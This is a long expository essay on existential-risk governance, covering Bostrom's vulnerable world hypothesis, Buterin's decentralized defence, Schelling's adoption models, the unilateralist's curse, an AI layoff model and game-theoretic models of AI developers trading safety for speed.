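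The solution is trivial only because Bostrom's definition of effective governance includes the power of enforcement. States would first have to create that power, and their incentives to arm also give them a reason not to take part. During the Cold War, governments spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and agreed to only limited disarmament after decades of effort. Bostrom treats this as evidence that the world badly lacks global governance, but it also suggests that such governance is hard to establish.

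Bostrom notes that, for the hypothesis, it would be enough if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. But trying to become that superpower could start the race that governance is supposed to prevent. Buterin objects on similar grounds to a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to race to a decisive advantage in AI and then force China to accept limits on its computing hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the flaws of a race with those of centralized power.

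Policing and governance offer little protection against Type-0 vulnerabilities, in which even well-coordinated actors would go ahead with a technology because they believe it is safe. More careful risk assessment could help, but only if it led someone to hold back and a less cautious group did not go ahead instead.

### Building the capacity before the danger is visible

Bostrom argues that if the world waits for a black ball to appear before accepting the risks of surveillance and world government, it could be too late. Governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate its terms and set up the institutions, and by the time the last reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, but the warning could be much shorter. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might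 explain the next week how anyone could use it for mass destruction, leaving the world days or even hours to respond.

Bostrom suggests building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended to use the system that way. He quotes a warning from Sanchez (2013) that a network of cameras in people's homes might operate lawfully for years, but would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands.

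### Could the remedy be worse than the danger?

A world government with these powers might never fall. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a global regime captured by a harmful ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argues that AI makes this more likely. Even the most despotic emperors could not pay attention to everything, so some freedom survived in distant places. Software that interprets surveillance data removes that limit, and robot armies would replace soldiers who might refuse orders.

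Bostrom offers three replies. Designers could require several independent parties to approve any use of the system and show each only the information it needs. A careful project begun in calm times might forestall a reckless one begun in a crisis. And even if the project did make totalitarianism more likely, the protection might justify that risk. He does not settle whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* pointed out that critics often overstate his position, which is that mass surveillance would be necessary only if a certain kind of black ball existed.

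The third reply depends on how bad each outcome would be. Bostrom's threshold for devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover, whereas a permanent global tyranny might count as an existential catastrophe. If the tyranny would be ten times as bad as the devastation, a system that lowered the chance of devastation by 10 percentage points would do more expected harm than good if it raised the chance of tyranny by more than 1 point. The case for the system is stronger if the black ball would cause extinction. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these chances.

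Ćirković defends Bostrom against critics such as Hobson and Corry (2023) by arguing that Bostrom's measures raise the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. That defence suits measures that governments adopt once they know what they face, but not a standby system, which they would have to build before knowing how large the threat is or whether there is one.

In his 2025 essay, Buterin quotes the passage about the freedom tag and objects that central authorities are often the source of risk. He writes that research funded by several governments may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The first example is disputed, but the argument does not depend on it. Governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules, and a surveillance system run by those governments might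 overlook the most dangerous laboratories. Bostrom's requirement of several independent approvals would help only if some of the approvers were outside the government's control.

### Decentralized defence

Buterin's alternative is "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. It is a form of differential technological development that favours defences that work without a central authority. He argues that free societies last longer where defence is easy, citing Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with very little central power. Better vaccines, air filters and computer security might make other countries easier to defend too.

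Buterin's scenario of a pandemic in 2042 shows how this could work against a Type-1 vulnerability. Buildings have good air filters, and pocket devices detect the new virus. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others and filtration halves this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then take precautions that stop them from passing the virus on, the number falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies away. The defence works without full compliance, and nobody has to identify the attacker in advance.

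Not every weapon has such a counter. Bostrom thinks there may be no protective technology against nuclear explosions. Defences can also make a Type-2a vulnerability worse, because a shield that could stop retaliation would make a first strike safer for the attacker. Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify as offensive or defensive, but thinks the distinction is still useful. He is encouraged by the history of smog and ozone depletion, where people deliberately developed new technology that fixed the damage done by the old. But people had decades to respond to those problems, and a black ball might leave no one to develop a fix.

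Buterin says the most compelling objection to his first essay came from people who work on AI safety. If superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years, there may be no time to build all these defences, so somebody also has to slow its arrival. He supports making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it does. If convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would add a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week, and nobody could approve one machine without approving all of them. He considers both measures temporary, since what requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

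This proposal brings Buterin's position closer to Bostrom's. Both would build a powerful control in advance, leave it unused until an emergency and divide the authority to operate it. Buterin's version would control industrial hardware, which is easier to count than people and can be tracked without watching their private lives. But it would not help against a pathogen or a bomb that requires no computers.

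### Mapping the dangers and shrinking the residual

Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies before anyone invents them. Like the "tech trees" in strategy games, the map would show which inventions lead to which others and where the dangerous ones lie. He compares its user to a car mechanic, who does not know every part in detail but knows roughly how the parts connect and which ones tend to fail. Researchers could begin with exploratory engineering, which asks what known physics would allow future engineers to build. They could then combine patent analysis, expert surveys and simulations, using methods that can handle vague and conflicting criteria. One team has already used such a method to choose among forecasting techniques for the aerospace industry.

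A map of all technology would be far more complicated. Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong about what was impossible, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the map can't be made. But past mistakes by sceptics do not show that this project would succeed, and the most dangerous inventions may be the ones least connected to existing knowledge. The apocalyptic residual could also use a good map to find dangerous technologies. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information, so the mapmakers might have to keep their best work secret.

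The other half of Ćirković's plan is to reduce the residual by opposing totalitarianism and deradicalizing people who have lived under it or adopted its ideas. He claims only that deradicalization would buy time. He also warns of a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually leads to totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people, who then provide a reason for more surveillance. The strength of this objection depends on the numbers. If a system stops 99 per cent of attackers, 80 out of 8,000 get through. If it also makes ten times as many people want to attack, 800 get through, which is perhaps enough to devastate civilization but still far fewer than the 8,000 there would be without the system. Deradicalization could therefore matter a great deal when an attack requires many people, but hardly at all when one is enough.

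### Buckling and fragile worlds

The online essay *The Buckling World Hypothesis* gives a reason to doubt that moderate state power could last as technology advances. A plastic ruler pushed gently at both ends stays straight, but beyond a certain force it buckles up or down. In the essay's model, the force represents technological progress and the ruler's curve represents state power. At a modest level of technology, tyrants cannot foresee every revolt and rebels cannot easily bring down a state, so power returns to a middle level. Beyond some threshold, individuals can threaten the state and the state can watch everyone. Governments then either seize enough power to become almost impossible to overthrow or collapse into anarchy that is very hard to recover from.

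Mathematicians call this pattern a pitchfork bifurcation. Its standard equation is d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − *x*³, where *x* would be how far state power is from its middle level and *r* how far technology is past the threshold. A small departure from the middle shrinks when *r* is negative, but when *r* is positive it grows until *x* reaches √*r* or −√*r*. If states behaved like this, a standby surveillance system would be risky once technology had passed the threshold, because even a slight move towards tyranny would tend to continue.

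A reader doubted that real rulers behave as the model in *The Buckling World Hypothesis* describes, or that the analogy is close enough to teach anything about states. The author replied that the same mathematics describes many physical and biological systems. That makes the model coherent, but it isn't evidence that governments follow it. The essay offers no measurements of state power, and it concedes that the model may be too deterministic and leaves out people's ability to pursue safer technologies. Independent courts, or the defensive technologies that Buterin favours, might keep the middle position stable for longer.

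David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), which Ćirković lists among the responses to Bostrom, concerns complexity and fragility as sources of existential risk. A civilization whose parts depended too heavily on one another might collapse without drawing a recognizable black ball. There would be no plotter for a Panopticon to catch, and a map of individual inventions could miss a danger that lay in the links between them. Local resilience might help more. Buterin expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from the blast and initial radiation, and he recommends tools that let people live without those chains. But spare capacity costs money, so a firm that keeps large reserves can lose customers to a cheaper rival that keeps none. Competition could therefore produce a fragility that none of the firms wanted.

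## Models of adoption by many actors

A firm deciding how much to keep in reserve has many rivals, and a two-player table cannot show how its best choice changes with theirs. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, used a pair of curves instead. He considered people who are all alike and who each face an either-or choice, with payoffs that depend only on how many others choose each way. For a technology, one curve gives the payoff to an adopter and the other the payoff to a non-adopter, and both run along an axis that counts the other adopters. (Schelling's own axis counts the people who show restraint, so his curves are the mirror image of these.)

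### When many equal actors fall into a trap

Suppose each of ten actors gains 3 by adopting a technology, and each adoption lowers every actor's payoff by 1, including the adopter's. Four points on each curve show the pattern.

| Other actors who adopt | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 6 | −4 | −6 |
| 9 | −7 | −9 |

Adopting is always better by 2, so all ten adopt and each gets −7. If nobody had adopted, each would have 0.

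More generally, let *n* equal actors each gain *b* by adopting, and let each adoption do a total harm *h* that falls equally on all of them. An adopter bears only *h*/*n* of the harm it causes, so adopting is dominant when *b* is greater than *h*/*n*. If everyone adopts, each actor gains *b* and bears *n* shares of *h*/*n*, or *h* in total. When *b* is less than *h*, this leaves everyone worse off than if no one had adopted. Adoption is therefore a trap when *h*/*n* < *b* < *h*. The example meets this condition, since *h*/*n* is 1, *b* is 3 and *h* is 10. With a thousand actors and the same harm per adoption, a benefit of only 0.02 would make adoption dominant, although each actor would end up almost 10 worse off.

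Schelling asked how many actors would have to abstain to be better off than if everyone adopted, even if all the others kept adopting. If four of the ten abstain, the six adoptions lower everyone's payoff by 6. The abstainers get −6, which is better than the −7 they would get if all ten adopted, and the adopters get −3. If only three abstained, they would still get −7, so the minimum is four. Schelling called this minimum *k*, and in the present model it is the smallest whole number greater than *nb*/*h*.

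Four of the remaining six could then gain from a second agreement, which would raise their payoff from −3 to −2. The last two adopters would get 1 each. They would have no joint reason to stop, since they would get 0 if they both abstained, but their adoption would lower the payoff of each of the other eight actors by 2. Schelling concluded that a coalition can be too large, because it may leave outsiders who have nothing to gain from forming their own coalition. The original coalition could still threaten to disband unless the outsiders joined.

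Restraint can also become harder as the number of actors grows. Schelling noted that if enough boats hunt whales without limit, no number of restrained whalers will gain from holding back. A lighthouse is easier to fund, because a fixed number of shipowners can cover the cost however many others use it for free. In whaling, each boat that holds back leaves more whales for the boats that don't, so the reward for staying out of an agreement grows as more boats join it. A technology that firms use to win scarce customers probably resembles whaling more than lighthouses.

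### Tipping points

The two curves in the ten-actor example never cross. In other cases they do, and an actor's best choice then depends on what the others choose, as in an assurance game. Schelling's example is carrying a visible weapon, which a person may want to do only if most other people do. People can then be stuck with their weapons because nobody wants to be the first to disarm. In a footnote, he asked whether nuclear weapons might be similar, with nations in place of individuals. He added that reliable weapons checks could help even if nobody could prohibit the weapons.

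People rarely all switch at the same point, so Schelling also ranked them by how many others would have to make a choice before they followed. Suppose the most eager people adopt once 20 per cent of the population has done so, the most reluctant adopt once 80 per cent has, and the rest are spread evenly in between. The tipping point is then 50 per cent. If 55 per cent adopt, 58 per cent want to, and the share climbs to 64, 73, 89 and finally 100 per cent. If 45 per cent adopt, only 42 per cent want to, and the share drops to 36, 27, 11 and then zero.

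A temporary push can therefore be enough to escape a bad outcome of this kind. A government that got adoption down from 100 to 45 per cent could then stop intervening. In a prisoner's dilemma, adoption would rise again as soon as the pressure stopped. Schelling treated this difference as a major division among his cases.

Whether a group faces a many-person prisoner's dilemma or a game with two equilibria may depend only on its size. Schelling described the dilemma as a game with two equilibria that lacks enough people to reach the second. For example, if abstaining becomes the better choice once 60 others abstain, a population of 100 can reach that point and stay there. A population of 50 is too small to reach it, so each member always does better to adopt, even if all 50 would gain from joint restraint.

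### Gains that cancel and rivals that disappear

In 1969, after a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, *Newsweek* asked why ice hockey players did not wear helmets. One player said it was foolish not to, but that he went without because the others did. He added that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players skate without helmets when they are free to choose, but in secret ballots they almost always favour a rule that requires them. Such ballots are a crude version of the test that Bursztyn and colleagues later applied to social media.

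The advantage of playing without a helmet is purely relative. Suppose going bareheaded carries an injury risk equivalent to losing 1, and a bareheaded player gains 3 against an opponent in a helmet, who loses 3. Going bareheaded is then better by 2 whatever the opponent does. If both go bareheaded, neither has an advantage, and each ends up with −1. A risk of 0.1 would also leave both worse off, because the gains cancel and only the risk remains. When a technology's benefits are entirely relative, any harm to the adopter that is smaller than the advantage leads everyone to adopt it and end up worse off.

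Real players also went without helmets out of vanity, according to the Chicago star Bobby Hull, and some feared ridicule. A rule addresses that fear. Schelling observed that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet that the league requires. Good intentions did not last long without a rule. Green's teammate Don Awrey vowed after the injury to wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but according to Schelling, he did not.

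The models so far assume that every actor survives whatever it chooses. In a market, firms that hold back may lose customers until they close. This matters most when some firms would accept lower profits to avoid a technology, because competition then removes the firms that would have abstained. Suppose adopters begin with a tenth of the market, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's grows by 20 per cent a year. They will have half the market after about 12 years and nine tenths after about 24, even if no firm changes its mind.

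Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, attributes a similar idea to Karl Marx under the name coercive competition. Firms do what they must to stay in business, and together they undermine the conditions they all need. But the loss of firms can weaken a trap. If only three of the ten actors in the first example remained, and each adoption still did a total harm of 10, each survivor would bear 3.33 of the harm from its own adoption. That is more than the benefit of 3, so all three would do better to stop, if they still could.

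### Three shapes of harm

When harm is proportional to the number of adopters, as in the ten-actor example, every actor that abstains helps the others. An actor that gives up the technology spares each of the other nine a harm of 1, however late it does so.

Harm may instead begin only past a threshold. In an example of Schelling's, a harbour has room for 40 vessels, and any more will clog it. If 90 of 100 shipowners agree to operate a third of the time, they have 30 vessels operating at any time, and the ten who refuse bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all of them must take part, because a single refusal would push the total above 40.

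If every actor knows how many adopters it takes to trigger the harm, each has a strong reason not to be the one who crosses that threshold. Suppose 100 actors each gain 3 by adopting, and each loses 50 if more than 40 adopt. Once 40 have adopted, the next would gain 3 and lose 50, so it stays out. The remaining conflict is over which 40 adopt. But if adoption reaches 42 or more, no actor can undo the harm by stopping alone. Each still gains 3 by adopting, so all 100 adopt and each ends with a net loss of 47.

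Actors seldom know where such a threshold lies. If it is equally likely to be at any number of adopters from 1 to 100, each adoption adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster. This lowers the adopter's own expected payoff by 0.5, less than the benefit of 3, so all 100 adopt and end at −47 each, as they do when harm is proportional to the number of adopters.

If instead a single adoption does all the harm, a lone adopter would gain 3 and lose 50, so nobody who knew this would go first, and general abstention is stable. But one adopter is enough to end it, because the others then lose nothing more by adopting too. A larger group is more dangerous because it is more likely to contain somebody who misjudges the harm or who, like the members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, doesn't care about it.

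### The unilateralist's curse

Misjudgement can be a problem even among actors who all want the best for everyone. If each can act alone and relies on its own judgement, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

Suppose five laboratories have each discovered the same method, and publishing it would do the world a net harm of 1. Each laboratory estimates the value of publication without consulting the others. The estimates are right on average, but each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each laboratory then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. The chance that at least one laboratory publishes is 58 per cent with five laboratories and 82 per cent with ten.

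Pooling their judgements would make the five much less likely to publish. The chance of publication falls to about 3 per cent if they publish only when a majority favours it, and to about 1 per cent if they publish only when the average of their estimates is positive.

Each laboratory could correct for this problem without talking to the others. Its decision to publish matters only if the other four have held back, and their restraint is evidence that publication is harmful. If each published only when its estimate was above 1, the chance of publication would fall from 58 to 11 per cent. If the method were instead beneficial, with a true value of +1, at least one of the five would still publish 97 per cent of the time.

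These remedies depend on the laboratories making independent errors. If all five relied on the same flawed calculation, comparing their conclusions would not reveal the flaw. Giving every laboratory a veto can also block beneficial publication. If the method had a true value of +1 and publication required all five estimates to be positive, the laboratories would publish only 42 per cent of the time.

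The laboratories gain nothing for themselves by publishing, so the usual remedies for a prisoner's dilemma, such as penalties, would not address the cause. In practice the two problems can occur together, because a laboratory that hopes to profit from publication has another reason to trust an optimistic estimate.

### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents an economic model of automation based on proportional harm. In the model, workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its workers with AI saves their wages, but the workers then have less to spend, and other firms bear most of that loss.

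In the model, *N* identical firms split a sector's revenue equally. Each task a firm automates saves it *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Each automated task also removes *ℓ* of spending from the sector. *ℓ* is the wage multiplied by the share of lost income that displaced workers do not recover and by the share of their income they spend in the sector. A friction *k* makes each task harder to automate than the last.

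If a firm automates a share *α* of its tasks and the average across all firms is *ᾱ*, its profit per worker changes by *sα* − *ℓᾱ* − *kα*²/2 compared with no automation anywhere. Per unit of extra automation, the firm gains *s*, loses *ℓ*/*N* in revenue and pays *kα* in friction, so it stops at *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*. This rate is a dominant strategy because it does not depend on what rivals do. Firms that maximized their joint profit would count the whole demand loss and stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap between the two rates, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, grows with the number of firms.

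Suppose the wage is 1 and the AI costs 0.30 per task, so *s* is 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income and spend half their income in the sector, so *ℓ* is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Let *k* be 1. The profit and income figures below are per original worker.

| | Tasks automated | Profit gained | Average worker income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint restraint | 35% | 0.061 | 0.755 |
| Two firms | 52.5% | 0.046 | 0.633 |
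| Ten firms | 66.5% | 0.012 | 0.535 |
| Very many firms | 70% | 0 | 0.510 |

Competition leaves both owners and workers worse off than they would be if firms jointly limited automation. But ten competing firms still earn slightly more than they would if no firm automated. In this example, firms overuse the technology, but its adoption is not collectively self-defeating for owners.

The last row shows zero only because the chosen numbers make the demand loss exactly half the saving. If *ℓ* were 0.45, then with very many firms, each would still automate 70 per cent of tasks, but its profit would be 0.07 per worker lower than before automation. In the starkest case, there is no friction and the saving is smaller than the demand loss (*s* < *ℓ*). Each firm then automates everything if *s* > *ℓ*/*N*, and all of them lose. Together, these inequalities are the condition derived earlier for *n* equal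 actors, with *s* as the benefit and *ℓ* as the total harm.

Better AI widens the gap. If AI also produces more than a worker would at the same task, a firm that automates faster than its rivals wins a larger share of sales. When all firms automate faster, these gains cancel, just as hockey players gain no advantage from going without helmets when everyone does it. Falk and Tsoukalas caution that the extra output would lower prices, so this result does not mean that better AI makes people poorer overall.

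Ganz reads the paper as Marx's coercive competition in the language of conventional economics. Competition is less coercive in the basic model, where a firm that refuses to automate keeps its equal share of revenue but earns less than it could. The firm loses sales to its rivals only in the version with more productive AI.

### Why a tax works in the model and other remedies fall short

A Pigouvian tax on each automated task can make a firm pay for the revenue it costs its rivals. The right rate is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.315 with ten firms. A firm then gains 0.70 from an automated task, pays 0.315 in tax and loses 0.035 of its own revenue, so it behaves as though its saving were 0.35 and automates 35 per cent of tasks. An inexact tax would still be useful. Lost profit grows with the square of the gap between the actual tax and the right one, so half the right tax would recover three quarters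 of the loss.

Whether owners benefit from the tax depends on how the government uses the revenue. The tax raises about 0.110 per original worker, which is more than the 0.061 that automation adds to profit under restraint. If the government returns the money to firms in equal lump sums, they keep the full 0.061. If it doesn't, they earn 0.049 less than they would with no automation, and less than under untaxed competition. Falk and Tsoukalas consider it more natural to spend the money on displaced workers, through wage insurance or retraining. Some of it would return to firms as spending, but owners would have much less reason to support the tax.

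A universal basic income does not change a firm's decision to automate, because it adds the same amount to demand whether or not the firm automates. It leaves *s*, *ℓ* and *N* unchanged, so ten firms still automate 66.5 per cent of tasks. It does raise workers' minimum living standard. The result applies to a payment that everyone receives from general revenue, and Falk and Tsoukalas say they are not judging every design. A tax on profits also leaves the decision unchanged, because the level of automation that maximizes profit also maximizes the 80 per cent that remains after a 20 per cent tax.

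Giving workers a share of profits reduces automation a little, because they spend some of the money in the sector. Even if the ten firms gave their workers all their profits, the automation rate would fall only from 66.5 to 63.6 per cent. No firm would share profits voluntarily, since each dollar given away brings back only a few cents in sales.

Bargaining between a firm and its own workers cannot solve the problem, because most of the lost revenue belongs to rival firms, which take no part in the bargaining. An agreement among firms could address it, but each member would have a reason to cheat. Suppose nine of the ten firms agree to maximize their joint profit. They automate 38.5 per cent of tasks and gain 0.051 per worker, compared with 0.012 without an agreement. The tenth firm keeps automating 66.5 per cent and gains 0.100, but would gain only 0.061 if it joined. Schelling foresaw this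 pattern, in which a coalition benefits its members but benefits outsiders more.

In this example, a partial agreement would recover most of the lost profit if it held. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that it would, because firms cannot easily see how much their rivals have automated, cheating is hard to detect among many firms, and much of the investment is irreversible, so punishment cannot undo a breach. A tax authority, unlike a rival firm, can demand payroll and procurement records. But it can act only within its own borders, and a tax in one country might push automation abroad unless other countries joined in or the government also taxed imports.

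The paper's abstract claims that only a tax can eliminate the excess automation, but under the paper's formula, re-employment could do so too. If displaced workers recovered all their income elsewhere, *ℓ* would be zero and the excess would disappear. If they found better-paid work, competing firms would automate too little. Retraining therefore acts on the cause of the problem, but it would not necessarily reduce automation. Raising the recovered share of income from 30 to 65 per cent would halve the excess, from 31.5 to 15.75 percentage points, even though ten firms would automate slightly more than before, because the best rate would rise to 52.5 per cent.

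### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent half there, ten firms would automate 63.6 per cent of tasks, and as the share of profits spent there approached 100 per cent, the gap would disappear. The trap therefore depends on money leaving the sector. In a whole economy, money that leaves one sector usually goes to another, where it may pay wages.

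Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modeling a single sector understates the problem, because a laid-off worker also buys less from every other industry. This is a good reason to expect wider losses from layoffs, but savings from automation can also spread across industries, through lower prices or through spending and investment by owners. A one-sector model cannot show which effect is larger, so it does not support the claim that adding sectors must make the problem worse.

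Falling wages reduce the excess automation but do not eliminate it. If unemployment pushed the wage down from 1 to 0.8, the saving from automation would fall to 0.50 and the demand loss to 0.28. Ten firms would then automate 47.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 22 per cent if they restrained themselves jointly. The improvement would also depend on lower wages for the workers who kept their jobs.

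New firms do not reliably help either. Each newcomer reduces the share of the demand loss that any one firm bears. In the frictionless version, the threat of automation can keep newcomers out. A few firms refrain from automating and remain profitable because they all know that one more competitor would make full automation the dominant strategy and wipe out the profit that attracted it.

The model covers one period, so it leaves out forces that work in opposite directions. Displaced workers find jobs over time, so the demand loss should shrink, and the tax should shrink with it. Investment in automation is hard to reverse, which is a reason to act early. Firms also interact repeatedly, so two or three large rivals might sustain restraint for the reason Parfit gave. The model already predicts less excess automation in concentrated industries, and repeated interaction would strengthen that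 prediction.

Governments and central banks could also respond to weak demand. Extra spending would not by itself change the incentive to automate, for the same reason that a basic income doesn't, but it would help if it got displaced workers back into jobs quickly.

The speed of re-employment is the assumption that matters most, and the evidence on it is mixed. Falk and Tsoukalas cite research that found large, lasting earnings losses among displaced workers, but they accept that past technologies often led to better-paid work in the end. Mass displacement by AI has yet to appear. Layoffs are low by historical standards, according to the journalist Sarah O’Connor in *The AI problem we feared is not the AI problem we got*, although she thinks young people may need help getting into work. Falk and Tsoukalas present the trap as a structural vulnerability rather than a current crisis. They propose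 looking for it in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. The sign would be falling profits alongside large layoffs, whereas ordinary models of competition predict that a technology that cuts costs will raise profits.

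## Models of rivals who trade safety for speed

In the automation model, firms gained nothing by finishing first, and the most harm they could do to one another was to shrink a market. In a race for a powerful and dangerous technology, a developer that skimps on safety may finish sooner, and its mistakes may harm everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of this choice between safety and speed, which several later models extend.

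### The 2016 model

In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A team whose capability is 0.3 lower than a rival's can therefore beat that rival if its safety level is more than 0.3 lower.

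After that, only the winner's safety matters. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between the teams ("enmity" in the paper). A disaster leaves every team with 0. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research, because organizations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But its chance of causing a disaster if it wins also rises by *ε*, and it wins with probability 1/*n*. The expected gain equals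 the expected loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1. If both are completely safe, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But either team could raise its payoff to 0.54 by lowering its own safety to about 0.82. Its rival then does best to cut its safety to about 0.70, and the cuts end only when both teams reach 0.5. At that point the chance of disaster is 50 per cent and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, though neither is more likely to win than when both were completely safe.

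If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams take fewer risks because they will probably win anyway. If everyone knows every team's capability, only the leader's margin over the second team, *Δ*, matters. If the leader's safety is *s* and the hostility between teams is *e*, the second team gets (1 − *e*)*s* by losing and *s* − *Δ* by cutting its safety to *Δ* below the leader's and winning. The second team therefore gains nothing by undercutting the leader as long as the leader's safety is at most *Δ*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and the second team would get 0.2 whether it won or lost.

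The table gives the winner's safety, which is never above 1, and the chance of disaster averaged over all possible capabilities. In the formulas, *k* stands for *en* − *e* + 1.

| Teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster when *μ* is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) | 0, once *μ* ≥ *en* |
| Their own | *c*/*k* | 1 − *nμ*/[(*n* + 1)*k*] | (*k*/*μ*)ⁿ/(*n* + 1), once *μ* ≥ *k* |
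| Everyone's | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] | 1 − [*μ*ⁿ⁺¹ − (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹]/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ], once *μ* ≥ *e* |

In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team were completely safe, so cutting corners affects only how dangerous its victory is.

### Teams, hostility and the weight of capability

These formulas show how the risk responds to each change in the two-team example.

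| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Hostility of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *μ* of 3 instead of 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A larger *μ* means that skill matters more in the race and skimping on safety matters less, which always lowers the risk. When *μ* is close to zero, the teams take no precautions. Since *μ* depends mostly on the technology, Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which skimping on safety saves little time. Lower hostility between teams never raises the risk, and they think trust, shared discoveries and joint projects could reduce hostility.

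Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability. In that case only low-capability teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to have low capability than the best of two. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. If all capabilities were public, the same change would raise the risk from 8 to 19 per cent.

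The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* states that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the model, complete ignorance is always safest, but publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own, as in the row with a hostility of 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in their discussion.

The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that safety reduces speed at a fixed rate and that society loses nothing if the technology arrives later, so complete safety is always best for the group.

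### Sharing the prize

Hostility in this model depends partly on who gets the money. A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to promote fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added it to the 2016 model and found that it could also make a race safer.

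Suppose the winner donates a share *τ* of the prize, and let *d* be how bad the firms consider the donation compared with a disaster, on the same scale as *e*. The winner and the losers both value the donation, so it matters less to them who wins. The firms then behave as if their hostility had fallen from *e* to *e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

If the firms in the two-team example with public capabilities pledge half the prize to causes they value highly (*d* = 0.2), their effective hostility falls from 1 to 0.56 and the risk of disaster falls from 67 to 45 per cent. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.36, because the greater chance that the prize arrives outweighs the smaller share each firm keeps. If they pledged the whole prize, they would have no reason to cut safety and each could expect a payoff of 0.8.

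The gains are much smaller if the firms care little about the good causes. With *d* = 0.8, pledging half would lower the risk only to 60 per cent and leave each firm with 0.14, less than it had without the clause, so neither would sign. At *d* = 1 the clause would not change their safety. The prize must also be something a winner can give away, such as profits. A state that wants military superiority could not give it away and still have it.

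Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm has to commit first. They also find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities, which is reassuring about the period before anyone wins. But a winner with enormous wealth might refuse to pay, and O'Keefe and colleagues worried that such a winner could disrupt legal proceedings against it.

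### When luck decides

In the 2016 model, the highest score always wins. Research is seldom so predictable, and in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), two states compete and the one with the lower score can win by luck. A state whose score is ahead by *x* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mx*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, and 88 per cent when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the chance that the higher score wins approaches certainty, as in the 2016 model.

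More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners does more to improve a state's chance of winning. If a state level with its rival lowers its safety by 0.2, its chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points in the first case and 38 in the second. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness when states know nobody's capabilities or only their own. When everyone's capabilities are public, they prove only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one settled by pure luck, and in their simulations the risk falls slightly once *m* passes about 20.

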